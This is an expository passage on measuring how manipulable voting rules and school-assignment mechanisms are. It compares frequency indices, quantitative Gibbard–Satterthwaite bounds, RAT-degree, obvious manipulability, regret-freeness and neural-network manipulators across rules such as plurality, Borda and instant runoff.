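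*Dictatorship versus manipulability* (Bednay, Moskalenko and Tasnádi, 2018) lists the Nitzan–Kelly index for several rules with alphabetical tie-breaking. The table gives its figures for three candidates as percentages. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise.

| Rule | 3 voters | 4 voters | 10 voters | 100 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 16.7 | 18.5 | 28.4 | 13.9 |
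| Veto | 26.4 | 27.5 | 27.8 | 12.8 |
| Borda | 23.6 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 8.3 |
| Copeland | 11.1 | 29.6 | 19.4 | 5.6 |
| Black | 11.1 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 6.5 |

How the rules rank by manipulability depends on the number of voters. Borda is manipulable at more profiles than plurality with three or four voters, but at fewer with ten or 100. With 100 voters, the share of profiles at which plurality is manipulable rises with the number of candidates, from 13.9 per cent for three to 18.7 for four and 22.7 for five.

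Tie-breaking can matter even more. Aleskerov and colleagues find that when a three-way tie counts as an outcome, the index for plurality with three voters is 22.2 per cent if voters prefer a certain win for their second choice to the tie, and zero if they don't. For veto, the index varies between 11.1 and 61.1 per cent depending on how voters compare ties.

All these figures assume *impartial culture*, under which every profile is equally likely. Voters choose their rankings independently and no candidate is more popular than another, so close results are much more common than in an electorate with a clear favourite. Under a common alternative, *impartial anonymous culture*, every possible count of how many voters hold each ranking is equally likely, so lopsided elections occur more often. Aleskerov, Yakuba and Sanver (2011) note that studies of frequency differ in their assumed distribution,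 measure, tie-breaking and choice of rules. Figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

### Distance from a dictatorship

A low index is not always a good sign, since a dictatorship scores zero. Bednay and colleagues warn that reducing the number of manipulable profiles may simply bring a rule closer to dictatorship. One example is the rule from an earlier section that elects voter 1's choice unless all the others agree on someone else. With ten voters and three candidates, any one of voters 2 to 10 can affect the winner only if the other eight of them all name the same candidate, so at most one profile in 243 is manipulable. But the rule differs from voter 1's dictatorship at only about one profile in 10,000.

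The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only one manipulable profile for such a rule. Quantitative versions of the theorem guarantee more when a rule is further from being strategyproof. They define the *distance* between two rules as the share of profiles at which the rules elect different candidates. A rule's distance from dictatorship is its distance from the nearest dictatorship. In the three-voter plurality election, any given voter's favourite loses in 10 of the 27 combinations of first choices, so this distance is 10/27, or about 0.37. For 100 voters, Bednay and colleagues use simulations to estimate it at 0.58.

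*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) extends a result that Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan presented in 2008. It defines voter i's *manipulation power* Mᵢ as the probability that, at a random profile, reporting a randomly chosen ranking gets her a better outcome than reporting her true one. Suppose a rule for three candidates is at distance at least ε from every dictatorship and from every rule with only two possible winners. Then the voters' manipulation powers add up to at least Cε⁶, where C is a positive constant that does not depend on the rule or the number of voters. If the rule is also *neutral*, meaning it treats all candidates alike, the sum is at least C′ε² for another such constant C′.

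In the plurality example, b and c each win in 7 of the 27 combinations, so the distance from a rule with two possible winners is 7/27. The distance from a dictatorship is larger, at 10/27, so ε is 7/27. Because alphabetical tie-breaking is not neutral, the theorem guarantees only that the manipulation powers add up to at least Cε⁶, or about 0.0003 × C, and Friedgut and colleagues describe their value of C as extremely low. The actual sum is 2/27, or about 0.07.

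Their proof uses Arrow's theorem, as Gibbard's did. If lies rarely work, the choice between a and b can depend only slightly on where voters rank c. They use such a voting rule to construct a second rule, which ranks the candidates for the whole group, satisfies Arrow's independence condition and rarely produces a cycle. A quantitative version of Arrow's theorem implies that this ranking rule is close to a dictatorship or almost always puts the same candidate first or last. The original voting rule is then close to a dictatorship or to having only two possible winners.

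*The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2010) gives a lower bound on the share of manipulable profiles for neutral rules with four or more candidates. The bound holds even if a manipulator may only rearrange four neighbouring candidates in her ranking.

Neutrality is a serious restriction because it often conflicts with anonymity. If two voters disagree about two candidates, an anonymous rule must favour one of the candidates. A rule can be both anonymous and neutral only if the number of candidates cannot be written as a sum of divisors of the number of voters, using only divisors greater than 1. With 100 voters and at least two candidates, this is possible only for three candidates. In *A Quantitative Gibbard Satterthwaite Theorem without Neutrality*, Mossel and Rácz remove the neutrality restriction and allow three or more candidates. They measure ε as the distance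 from the nearest strategyproof rule of any kind, including a dictatorship over only some of the candidates.

| Result | Candidates | Must the rule be neutral? | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | no | sum of manipulation powers ≥ Cε⁶ |
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | yes | sum of manipulation powers ≥ C′ε² |
| Isaksson and colleagues | m ≥ 4 | yes | share of manipulable profiles ≥ ε²/(10⁴n³m³⁰) |
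| Mossel and Rácz | m ≥ 3 | no | share of manipulable profiles ≥ ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷m¹⁶⁶) |

### What the bounds mean for real elections

The lower bounds on the share of manipulable profiles shrink only polynomially in the number of voters. So if all profiles are equally likely, a rule that is far from every strategyproof rule cannot make manipulable profiles exponentially rare as the electorate grows. This weakens the case for relying on computational hardness to prevent manipulation. Someone who repeatedly draws a random profile and shuffles four neighbouring candidates on one ballot will find a successful lie after a number of attempts that, on average, grows only polynomially. But Friedgut and colleagues point out that these successes may all belong to a few voters, and that most voters may have no useful lie or no efficient way to find one.

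The bounds are too low to be useful as estimates. With 100 voters and four candidates, the last formula in the table gives about 10⁻²⁷³ even if ε is 1, its largest conceivable value, while the actual share for plurality is about 19 per cent. Mossel and Rácz say that their bound is not tight and that they did not try to optimise it.

Some decline in the chance of manipulation is unavoidable as the electorate grows. Under plurality, a single voter can change the winner only if the leading candidates are tied or one vote apart. When all profiles of n voters are equally likely, the typical margin grows like √n, so the chance of such a close result falls like 1/√n. At that rate, the 13.9 per cent for three candidates and 100 voters would fall to about 1.4 per cent with 10,000 voters and 0.14 per cent with a million. Groups face a similar limit. *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022) cites a proof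 by Procaccia and Rosenschein that, when voters' preferences are independent, a group that grows more slowly than √n can almost never manipulate a positional rule in a large electorate.

Real elections may offer far fewer opportunities for manipulation, because real ballots are not uniformly random. If each voter independently has a 50 per cent chance of supporting a, 30 per cent of supporting b and 20 per cent of supporting c, the probability of a near-tie under plurality falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. Friedgut and colleagues note that no quantitative theorem could cover every distribution, because some distributions always produce a profile at which nobody can manipulate. Estimating how often people could manipulate an actual election requires data about how they vote.

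### Comparing mechanisms profile by profile

*School Admissions Reform in Chicago and England* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2013) compares mechanisms without assuming which profiles are likely. A mechanism is manipulable at a profile if someone can gain by lying there. The paper defines mechanism A as *more manipulable* than mechanism B if A is manipulable at every profile where B is, and also at some profile where B is not. A is then at least as likely as B to be manipulable under any distribution of profiles. The comparison uses only people's rankings, not utilities. But often neither mechanism is more manipulable than the other, because each is manipulable at some profile where the other is not.

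In 2009, more than 14,000 students applied for 3,040 places at nine selective high schools in Chicago. The city used a version of the Boston mechanism that considered four choices from each student, and every school gave priority by the same composite score. After collecting the applications, officials noticed that high-scoring students were missing out on places because of the order in which they had listed the schools. They abandoned the mechanism and asked everyone to rank the schools again. The new mechanism took students in order of score and gave each one her highest-ranked school that still had a place.

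Suppose schools A and B have one place each, and students 1, 2 and 3 have the highest, middle and lowest scores. Students 1 and 2 prefer A to B, and student 3 prefers B to A. Under the old mechanism, student 1 gets A and student 3 gets B in the first round, so student 2 gets no place. She could have got B by ranking it first. Under the new mechanism, she gets B by ranking the schools honestly, and nobody can gain by lying.

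The new mechanism was still manipulable because it also considered only four choices. A student whose four favourite schools were full before her turn would have done better to list a less popular one. But Pathak and Sönmez prove that the old mechanism was more manipulable.

To see why, suppose nobody can gain by lying under the old mechanism at some profile. Then no student prefers another school that has a free place or has admitted someone with a lower score, because she could have got in by listing that school first. So each student, taken in order of score, has her favourite of the schools that still have places. The old mechanism assigns students only to schools among their first four choices, so the new one produces the same assignment despite its limit. Nobody can improve on that assignment by lying under the new mechanism, so it is not manipulable at this profile either.

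They also prove a broader result. When students rank every school, the old mechanism is at least as manipulable as any mechanism that denies a student her first choice only if that school is full and admits no one with a lower score. In 2010, Chicago began considering six choices instead of four, which reduced manipulability further.

In 2007, a national code in England banned "first preference first" systems, in which some schools gave priority to students who had ranked them higher. The Boston mechanism is the special case in which all schools do this. Many local authorities switched to deferred acceptance with a limited number of choices. Pathak and Sönmez show that if students can list at least two schools, a first-preference-first system is more manipulable than deferred acceptance with the same limit. Allowing more choices makes deferred acceptance less manipulable. Kent, for example,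 moved from the Boston mechanism with three choices to deferred acceptance with four.

As far as Pathak and Sönmez know, economists did not guide the reforms in Chicago or England. They take this as evidence that officials themselves dislike mechanisms that reward strategic behaviour. But Seattle, which adopted deferred acceptance in 1999, returned to the Boston mechanism in 2009.

### The incentive ratio

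These comparisons between school mechanisms don't depend on how much a liar gains. The *incentive ratio* is the largest factor by which a participant can multiply her utility by lying. Hartman and colleagues discuss it as an alternative to their own measure.

The auctions in an earlier section illustrate the incentive ratio. In the average auction, w is the weight of the winner's own bid in the price. If a bidder's value v is higher than the highest rival bid m, she gains (1 − w)(v − m) by bidding honestly and almost v − m by bidding just above m. If v is lower than m, she cannot gain by lying. The incentive ratio is therefore 1/(1 − w). It is 2 with equal weights and 100 with w = 0.99, although the RAT-degree is n − 1 in both cases. A second-price auction has a ratio of 1. A first-price auction has no finite ratio, because honest bidders gain nothing.

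The ratio requires utilities with a meaningful zero. If we added 100 to a bidder's utility for every outcome, her choices would stay the same but the ratio would shrink. In an auction, leaving without the good and without paying is a natural zero, but a voter's ranking contains no numbers. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a voter whose lie changes the winner from her fourth choice to her third. She gains a lot if she likes her first three choices almost equally and the fourth much less, but very little if she dislikes the third and fourth almost equally. Aleskerov and Kurbanov's I₂ and I₃ avoid the problem by counting places, but they treat every step down the ranking as equally important.

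### How strongly someone prefers her first choice

Another approach is to find the utilities for which honest reporting is the best strategy. Mennle and Seuken (2014), in *Partial Strategyproofness*, apply it to mechanisms that assign objects, such as school places, by lottery. One such mechanism, *Probabilistic Serial*, treats each object as a unit of probability. Everyone "eats" from her favourite remaining object at the same speed until she has eaten one unit in total. Her share of each object is her chance of getting it.

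Suppose there are three people and three objects. Person 1 ranks them a, b, c, person 2 ranks them b, a, c, and person 3 ranks them b, c, a. If person 1 is honest, she has a to herself until the others finish b at time ½. Person 2 then joins her, and they finish a at time ¾. If she claims to rank b first, all three share b until time ⅓, and she then shares a with person 2.

| Person 1's report | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c |
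|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (honest) | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| b, a, c (lie) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The lie lowers her probability of getting a by 1/4 and raises her probability of getting b by 1/3. If c is worth 0 to her and b is worth at most 3/4 as much as a, she does at least as well by being honest as by lying.

Mennle and Seuken generalise this condition. For a number r between 0 and 1, they require that r × (u(x) − u_min) ≥ u(y) − u_min whenever a person prefers x to y, where u is her utility and u_min is her utility for her last choice. A mechanism's *degree of strategyproofness* is the largest r for which honesty is optimal for everyone who meets this requirement, whatever the others report. A strategyproof mechanism has degree 1. Probabilistic Serial has degree 3/4 with three people and three objects, and 1/2 with four of each. Its degree approaches 1 as the numbers of people and copies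 of each object grow.

The measure does not depend on what participants believe others will report, but it assumes that they maximise expected utility and know how the lotteries work. Someone who does not meet the condition may gain from lying, although Mennle and Seuken show that any gain is small if the degree is close enough to 1.

They prove that a mechanism has a positive degree exactly when it satisfies two conditions. First, when someone moves an object up one place in her ranking, her chance of getting it must rise or all her chances must stay the same. Second, swapping two neighbouring objects must not change her chances of getting anything she ranks above both. A strategyproof mechanism must also leave her chances of getting anything she ranks below both unchanged.

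This makes it possible to distinguish two versions of the Boston mechanism that Pathak and Sönmez's comparison cannot rank. In the classical version, a student who knows that her second choice will fill up in the first round can improve her chances at her third choice by listing it second. She loses nothing by doing this, however much she prefers the full school. In the *adaptive* version, students apply in each round to their best school that still has places, so skipping full schools brings no advantage. When a lottery decides the priorities, the adaptive version has a positive degree. The classical version has degree 0 if there are at least four students and four schools, with exactly as many places as students.

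With four students, four schools and one lottery for all of them, the adaptive version has degree 1/3. A student who values the schools at 9, 3, 1 and 0 meets the condition, so she cannot gain by lying. A student who values them at 6, 2, 1 and 0 fails it because her third choice is worth half as much as her second, yet she cannot gain by lying either. The degree can therefore understate how many people should be honest. Mennle and Seuken prove that the condition cannot be weakened in general, since for any utilities that violate it, there is another mechanism with at least the same degree under which someone with those utilities can gain by lying.

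### How many honest votes a lie is worth

Berker and colleagues measure a voter's gain from manipulation without utilities or probabilities, by counting how many extra copies of her honest ballot would serve her at least as well as her best lie. A rule's *manipulation leverage* is the smallest k such that adding k or more copies is enough in every profile. A strategyproof rule has leverage 0 if extra honest votes never hurt the voter who casts them.

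In the three-voter Borda election in the first section, voter 1 ranks b, a, c and the other two rank a, b, c. By lying, she creates a tie between a and b at four points, which b wins. A second copy of her honest ballot would also make b win, because a and b would then tie at six points. Berker and colleagues prove that the leverage of the Borda count with m candidates is m − 2, regardless of the number of voters, so it is 1 here.

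With n voters, the leverage of plurality is (n − 1)/2, rounded up. Suppose there are 100 voters and ties go to a, then b, then c. One voter ranks c, a, b, and of the others, 50 vote for b and 49 for a. She can elect a instead of b by voting for a. Additional honest votes like hers would go to c, so they would help her only if there were enough to elect c, which takes 50. For instant runoff, the leverage is n − 1, or 99 with 100 voters.

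Under veto, adding any number of copies of a voter's honest ballot may fail to achieve what one dishonest ballot can. If the voter ranks a, b, c and b is ahead of a, each honest copy gives a and b one point each, so b stays ahead. A single dishonest veto of b may elect a. The same problem arises under any positional rule that gives first and second place equal points.

Berker and colleagues also prove a quantitative counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, showing that no anonymous and onto rule can keep its leverage below m − 2 for every number of voters. The Borda count achieves this bound. Plurality has lower leverage than Borda only when there are many candidates and few voters, as when a committee of five chooses among ten applicants.

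## Why different measures rank the same rules differently

The same rule can score well on the RAT-degree and badly on the measures in the previous section, or the reverse, without any of the measures being mistaken. They can disagree because they are based on different assumptions about what a manipulator knows and what would persuade her to lie.

### Lies that rarely help and never hurt

Under the *unanimity rule with a status quo*, a club would keep its current president unless every member named the same replacement. Maus, Peters and Storcken prove in *Anonymous Voting and Minimal Manipulability* that this rule has the fewest manipulable profiles of all anonymous, onto, tops-only rules when there are at least three candidates and more voters than candidates.

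With candidates x, y and z, a member can gain by lying only if everyone else names the same challenger, say x, and she ranks y first, x second and z last. If she honestly names y, z stays in office, but if she names x, x wins. The share of manipulable profiles is n/3ⁿ for n voters, which is 4.9 per cent for four voters and less than 0.02 per cent for ten. Under plurality, the share is 18.5 per cent for four voters and 28.4 per cent for ten.

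The proof uses the fact that an anonymous rule with one manipulable profile must have many. Suppose there are n voters and m candidates, with m at least four and n larger than m. If a voter can manipulate at a profile where the voters have four or more different favourites, she could also manipulate if the same favourites were distributed differently among the voters. Maus and colleagues show that the rule then has at least n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 × ((m − 1)!)ⁿ manipulable profiles, while the status-quo rule has only n(m − 1)(m − 2)/2 × ((m − 1)!)ⁿ. A rule with the fewest manipulable profiles therefore has none with four or more different favourites, and the same candidate must win at all these profiles. Similar counts show that this candidate also wins when there are only two or three different favourites, so any other candidate can win only if every voter ranks it first.

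Yet Yoshimura shows that this rule has RAT-degree 1, however many voters there are. Suppose the member who ranks y, x, z knows that one other member will name x. Then y can no longer win, so an honest ballot is certain to keep z. If she names x instead, the result is either x or z, so she has a safe manipulation. Without this information, naming x would be risky, because everyone else might name y.

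Both results arise because the outcome hardly ever depends on one ballot. A lie therefore rarely helps, but a voter also needs very little information to be sure that it cannot hurt. In a club of ten, the lie succeeds only if the other eight members also name x. If each is equally likely to name any candidate, the chance of this is one in 6,561. A member who dislikes lying even slightly would probably not bother, so the count of profiles describes her incentives better than the RAT-degree does. This does not justify adopting the rule, which Maus and colleagues consider too rigid for most elections. They present their result as a lower bound for comparing other rules.

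### Preferences that could ever reward a lie

Arribillaga and Massó (2016), in *Comparing generalized median voter schemes according to their manipulability*, start from a voter's own preferences, which she certainly knows. For each preference she might hold, they ask whether she could gain by lying for at least one combination of the others' reports. They call one rule *at least as manipulable* as another if, for every voter, every preference that allows her to gain by lying under the second rule also allows her to do so under the first.

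Five voters again choose a tax rate of 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 per cent. If the designer puts all four fixed ballots at 30, a voter whose favourite is 30 can guarantee it by voting honestly, so she never has a reason to lie. Under the ordinary median rule, she may have a reason to lie. Suppose she ranks the rates 30, 10, 20, 40, 50 from best to worst, and the others vote for 10, 10, 20 and 20. If she votes honestly, the rate is 20, but if she votes for 10, it is 10, which she prefers.

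The difference comes from the options left open, Arribillaga and Massó's term for the outcomes that are still possible after a voter reports honestly. Roughly, she can gain by lying if her preferences are not single-peaked over these options. The ordinary median leaves every rate possible, so a voter with any preference that isn't single-peaked can gain by lying. For an odd number of voters, Arribillaga and Massó therefore place the median among the most manipulable rules in its family, while Yoshimura finds that it has the family's highest RAT-degree.

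Their criterion cannot distinguish the median from the rule that picks the second-highest vote, even though with five voters the median has RAT-degree 3 and the other rule has RAT-degree 2. Once the other four votes are fixed, either rule gives a voter the rate she names if it lies between a lower limit u and an upper limit v, and otherwise gives the nearer limit. Two votes at u and two at v produce these limits under the median, while three at u and one at v produce them under the second-highest rule. A fully informed voter can therefore face the same choices under both rules.

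The rules differ in how much a less informed voter can infer. If the rule picks the second-highest vote, a voter who wants the lowest rate can be sure it cannot win after learning of two votes for higher rates, whereas the median requires three.

The quota rules show a similar reversal. Rules in which every quota lies between 2 and n − 1 are all equally manipulable by Arribillaga and Massó's criterion, and no quota rule is more manipulable. These rules include simple majority on each object, which has the highest RAT-degree when n is odd. No quota rule is less manipulable than one in which every quota is 1 or n, but such a rule has a RAT-degree of only 1. If a swimming pool needs only one vote, a councillor who wants it can secure it by voting honestly. But a councillor whose favourite outcome excludes the pool may learn that a colleague will vote for it. She then knows that it will be approved,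 and may have a safe manipulation on another project.

This criterion does not help compare *neutral* rules, which treat all candidates alike. In *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda*, Teplova and Ianovski point out that if a voter with one preference can gain by lying under a neutral rule, so can a voter with any other preference, because renaming the candidates turns one ranking into any other. They therefore try Pathak and Sönmez's comparison, which is based on whether one rule is manipulable at every profile where another is. No two k-approval rules can be ranked this way. Plurality and veto illustrate the problem with four voters and three candidates, when ties are broken first in favour of candidate *a*.

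| The four honest ballots | Plurality | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| b, a, c from all four voters | b wins, and nobody can gain by lying | a beats b on the tie-break, and any voter can elect b by vetoing a |
| b, a, c twice; a, b, c; c, a, b | b wins, and the last voter can elect a by voting for it | a wins, and nobody can gain by lying |

Plurality and veto are each manipulable at a profile where the other is not, so neither is more manipulable by that comparison. The RAT-degree can rank them, with plurality at 2 and veto at 1, because it gives each rule a single number, taken from the situation that most favours the manipulator.

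### Totals and named ballots

Nurmi judged plurality the most vulnerable of the procedures he compared, because a manipulator needs only the first-choice totals. But according to Hartman and colleagues, plurality has the highest RAT-degree of the positional rules, up to a small constant. Suppose there are 100 voters, one of whom prefers c to b and b to a. She learns from a poll that the other 99 will cast 48 votes for a, 48 for b and three for c. She can infer from these three totals that c cannot win and that her vote can decide between a and b.

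Now suppose there is no poll, but 50 people have told her how they will vote, 25 for a and 25 for b. She knows half the electorate's votes and still cannot rule out a victory for her first choice, c, because the other 49 voters may all vote for c. With 50 known votes, she could rule it out, and so lie safely, only if all 50 were for the same rival. To manipulate plurality, she needs a little information about every ballot, which totals provide and individual conversations do not.

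Nurmi's assumption therefore suits elections with reliable polls. The RAT-degree suits a committee whose members find out one another's intentions in private.

The ranking of plurality and veto also reverses when the type of information changes. As an earlier section showed, a voter who knows only the winner can safely manipulate plurality but not veto, given enough voters. A plurality voter can learn from the winner's name that her favourite cannot win, but a veto voter cannot learn from it how far behind her last choice is. Individual ballots help the veto voter more, because she may need fewer of them to rule out her last choice than a plurality voter needs to rule out her favourite.

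### Best cases and worst cases

In *Obvious Manipulations* (2020), the economists Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill proposed a condition for people who cannot think through everything others might report. An *obvious manipulation* is a lie that improves either the best or the worst outcome a participant could get, compared with telling the truth. A mechanism that allows no such lies is *not obviously manipulable* (NOM). *Worst-case Strategy-proofness* (2026) restates this as a requirement that honesty be both a *maximax* strategy (one with the best possible best case) and a *maximin* strategy (one with the best possible worst case).

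RAT and NOM both assume that the participant knows nothing about the others' reports. But to recognise a safe manipulation, she must compare lying with honesty separately for each combination of these reports. NOM compares the best outcome of lying with the best outcome of honesty, and the worst with the worst, even when the outcomes being compared result from different reports by the others. *Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism* (2022) cites a theorem by Troyan and Morrill that obvious manipulations are exactly the lies that someone can recognise without reasoning case by case.

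A mechanism can have a high RAT-degree and still be obviously manipulable. In the average auction with equal weights, a bidder with a value of 100 does best when nobody else bids anything. She then pays 50 and gains 50 if she bids honestly, but pays 35 and gains 65 if she bids 70. Bidding 70 improves her best case, so it is an obvious manipulation, even though the auction's RAT-degree is n − 1. A risk-avoiding bidder rejects the lie because it might lose her the good at a price she would have been happy to pay, while a bidder who considers only the best case ignores that risk.

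Yoshimura's voting example is the three-voter rule from an earlier section, which elects b if anyone names b. Its RAT-degree is 2, the highest possible for three voters under his three conditions. A voter who ranks a, b, c may get c if she is honest, but she can guarantee b by naming it. This improves her worst case, so the rule is not NOM. The lie is still risky, because if the other two voters both name a, she gets b instead of her favourite, a.

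Conversely, the unanimity rule with a status quo is NOM but has a RAT-degree of only 1. An honest voter who wants to replace the status quo gets either her favourite or the status quo. If she names another challenger, she gets either that challenger or the status quo, so neither her best case nor her worst case improves.

For quota rules, the two conditions nearly coincide. Yoshimura combines his formula with a result from *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (2022) to show that a quota rule is NOM exactly when its RAT-degree is at least 2. Suppose five councillors vote on a swimming pool that needs one vote and a block of changing rooms that needs three. One councillor's preferences, from best to worst, are to build neither, both, only the pool, and only the changing rooms. Voting for the pool is an obvious manipulation for her, because it guarantees that the pool is built and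 so rules out her worst case.

If she instead knows that a colleague will vote for the pool, she can safely vote for the changing rooms, so the degree is 1. In both cases, the problem is that a single vote settles the question of the pool. When every quota is between 2 and n − 1, no single vote settles any question. Each councillor then faces the same best and worst cases whatever she reports, and she needs to know at least two other votes to manipulate safely. NOM treats all these rules alike, but the RAT-degree distinguishes among them.

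According to research by Haris Aziz and Alexander Lam, cited in *Worst-case Strategy-proofness*, most voting rules are not obviously manipulable (NOM). With enough other voters, any candidate can win regardless of what a single voter reports, so no lie changes her best or worst case. NOM is more informative about other mechanisms. For example, the Boston mechanism and auctions in which winners pay their own bids are obviously manipulable, while deferred acceptance in which the schools propose is NOM.

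In cake-cutting, Bu and colleagues prove that one of their risk-avoiding truthful mechanisms is obviously manipulable. They also prove that the moving-knife procedure, which is not risk-avoiding truthful, is NOM. However, they note that Josué Ortega and Erel Segal-Halevi proved the procedure obviously manipulable, so this second example probably depends on how one formalises it.

NOM can be too lenient when a lie changes the outcome in many cases but leaves the best and worst possible outcomes unchanged. *Non-Obvious Manipulability in Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games* returns to sorting people into groups by numbers that express how much they want to be together. No RAT mechanism here can guarantee a positive fraction of the highest possible welfare. But if people may report numbers of any size, every mechanism that maximises welfare is NOM, because whatever one person reports,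 the others' numbers can be large enough to place her in any group.

In the earlier example with two people, one mildly dislikes the other and reports −1 instead of −0.1. Whether or not she lies, her best case is being apart and her worst is being together, so NOM does not count this as a manipulation. Yet the lie is a safe manipulation, and someone who wants to be left alone can easily see that she should exaggerate. The RAT criterion is more convincing here.

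The same paper shows that a mechanism can stop being NOM when the designer restricts the permitted reports. Suppose all numbers must lie between −1 and 1, and the mechanism separates the two people if the first reports −1 and their numbers add up to zero. By reporting −1, the first person can now guarantee that they stay apart, which improves her worst case. A strategyproof mechanism remains strategyproof under any such restriction, because removing possible reports can't make a lie helpful if it never helped before. RAT, like NOM, can fail under a restriction, because the excluded reports may be the ones that made a lie risky.

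### Regret after the outcome

In 2018, Marcelo Fernandez proposed another condition for matching markets. A participant who told the truth sees the outcome and works out which reports by the others could have produced it. She *regrets* her honesty if some lie would have been at least as good against all of those reports and better against at least one. A mechanism satisfies *regret-free truth-telling* if this can never happen.

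When only the winner of a vote is announced, a rule is regret-free exactly when no voter can safely manipulate after a poll that counts her honest answer and names only the winner, so the results about such polls carry over. Veto is regret-free if there are at least 2m − 2 voters, while plurality and Borda are not if there are at least three candidates and four voters. However, veto ranks below both by RAT-degree.

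Regret-free truth-telling is a very strict condition for tops-only rules. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fernandez (2022), in *Regret-free truth-telling voting rules*, prove that it is equivalent to strategyproofness for them when voters may hold any strict ranking. To see why, suppose that some voter's honest ballot elects w and that she could have elected someone better by lying. Now take a voter with the same favourite who ranks w last. Her honest ballot is the same, so w still wins. Since no outcome is worse for her than w, the lie could not have hurt her, and it might have helped, so she regrets being honest. ∎

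Arribillaga and colleagues' condition therefore rejects the median, plurality and the status-quo rule alike, although their RAT-degrees differ greatly.

Regret-free truth-telling implies RAT under the definition given here, although Hartman and colleagues write that neither property implies the other. If someone has a safe manipulation while knowing nothing, then by the earlier result about finer information, she still has one after seeing some outcome of an honest report, and she then regrets her honesty. The converse fails because plurality is RAT but not regret-free.

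The table compares the three conditions for large electorates with a fixed tie-break, except in the last row.

| Rule | RAT-degree | NOM | Regret-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | about n/2 | yes | no |
| Veto with m candidates | about n/m | yes | yes |
| Median with an odd number of voters | (n + 1)/2 | yes | no |
| Unanimity with a status quo | 1 | yes | no |
| One vote elects b, three voters | 2 | no | no |

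### Manipulators who accept risk

Many people will accept a small risk for a large enough gain, and the RAT-degree does not describe them. In the earlier three-voter Borda election, voter 1 ranks b, a, c and considers reporting b, c, a. Suppose she knows that one of the other ballots is c, a, b and thinks the six possibilities for the last ballot are equally likely. Lying elects b instead of a in one case, elects c instead of a in another, and makes no difference in the other four.

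She has no safe manipulation. But if b is worth 1 to her, a is worth 0.2 and c is worth 0, lying gives her one chance in six of gaining 0.8 and one chance in six of losing 0.2, for an average gain of 0.1. If a were worth 0.8 instead, she would lose 0.1 on average. Whether a voter like her should lie depends on her utilities and on how likely she thinks each ballot is.

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) used neural networks to test how well manipulators of this type do. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes using examples. In each simulated election, the network received one voter's utilities and a summary of the electorate's preferences, then chose a ranking for her to submit. Everyone else voted honestly.

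Holliday and colleagues trained more than 100,000 networks of 26 sizes. The elections had between five and 21 voters and three to six candidates. The networks received one of six summaries:

- each candidate's number of first places;
- the order of the candidates by first places;
- the majority's choice between each pair of candidates;
- the exact margin for each pair;
- the order of these margins by size;
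- the candidates who would win if everyone voted honestly.

Profit here is the voter's expected gain over honest voting, divided by the difference in utility between her favourite and her last choice. In the Borda example, it is 0.1. The profit of an ideal manipulator, who knows every ballot and always submits the best reply, serves as a comparison.

The eight voting methods included plurality, Borda, Black's rule and instant runoff. *Minimax*, also called the Simpson rule, elects the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is the narrowest. *Nanson's* method repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores. *Split Cycle* resolves majority cycles, such as a beating b, b beating c and c beating a, by discarding the narrowest victory in each cycle and electing whoever is then undefeated. *Stable Voting* chooses among the Split Cycle winners when there are several.

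Plurality and especially Borda were highly manipulable even with limited information. Networks could profit from manipulating Borda when they knew only which candidate the majority preferred in each pair, and smaller networks could learn to do this than could learn to manipulate Stable Voting. Black's rule, which uses the Borda count when there is no Condorcet winner, seemed to inherit some of Borda's manipulability.

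Instant runoff was much more resistant to networks with limited information, although an ideal manipulator could exploit it more profitably than some other methods. Minimax and Split Cycle were the most resistant overall. When networks knew only who would win an honest election, the best of them made 30 to 40 per cent of the ideal manipulator's profit against instant runoff. Against Minimax and Split Cycle, they made almost no profit or did worse than honest voters.

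The first-place totals clearly helped networks manipulate plurality, which supports Nurmi's view of it. The order of the candidates alone was about as useful. With six candidates, the totals were not enough to manipulate the other methods profitably, except perhaps Borda, and then only slightly. The result for instant runoff also agrees with Nurmi's judgment that it is among the least vulnerable procedures.

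The result for Minimax contrasts sharply with Gori's index τ, by which Simpson and Borda were the easiest of five rules to manipulate. τ depends on whether rough tallies permit a safe manipulation in at least one situation, while the networks' profit is an average over many random elections. A rule can allow a safe manipulation in one situation and still give voters little to gain on average. Under the status-quo rule, an extreme case, even a fully informed manipulator can gain in only one election in 59,049 when there are ten voters and three candidates and all profiles are equally likely.

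The RAT-degree barely distinguishes plurality from Borda, since both have degrees of about n/2. Instant runoff with three candidates has a degree of at least n/2. A lie that keeps the voter's favourite in first place cannot help, because her lower rankings matter only in a contest between the other two. A lie that moves her favourite down can hurt as long as she and the voters she knows nothing about form a majority, by the same argument as for plurality. So the degree ranks instant runoff at least as high as plurality, but it does not measure how much more often or more profitably voters could manipulate plurality using a poll.

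An average over random elections depends on how the elections are generated. Holliday and colleagues used three models. In the first, voters' utilities for the candidates were independent random numbers. In the second, a Mallows model, voters' rankings clustered around a common one. In the third, voters and candidates had random positions on a plane, and voters preferred closer candidates. Networks gained most from manipulating under the first model and least under the third, where even the best network could not profitably manipulate Minimax, Nanson or Split Cycle. The relative usefulness of the summaries was similar under all three models.

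The numbers of voters and candidates also affected the results. Stable Voting was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more so with ten, because an even number of voters allows exact ties between pairs of candidates. As the number of candidates rose from three to six, the ideal manipulator's profit increased, but the networks achieved a smaller share of it. Computational hardness did not reliably prevent manipulation. Deciding whether a voter can make a chosen candidate win under Nanson's method is NP-hard when the number of candidates is unlimited, but networks still learned to manipulate it profitably under the first two models.

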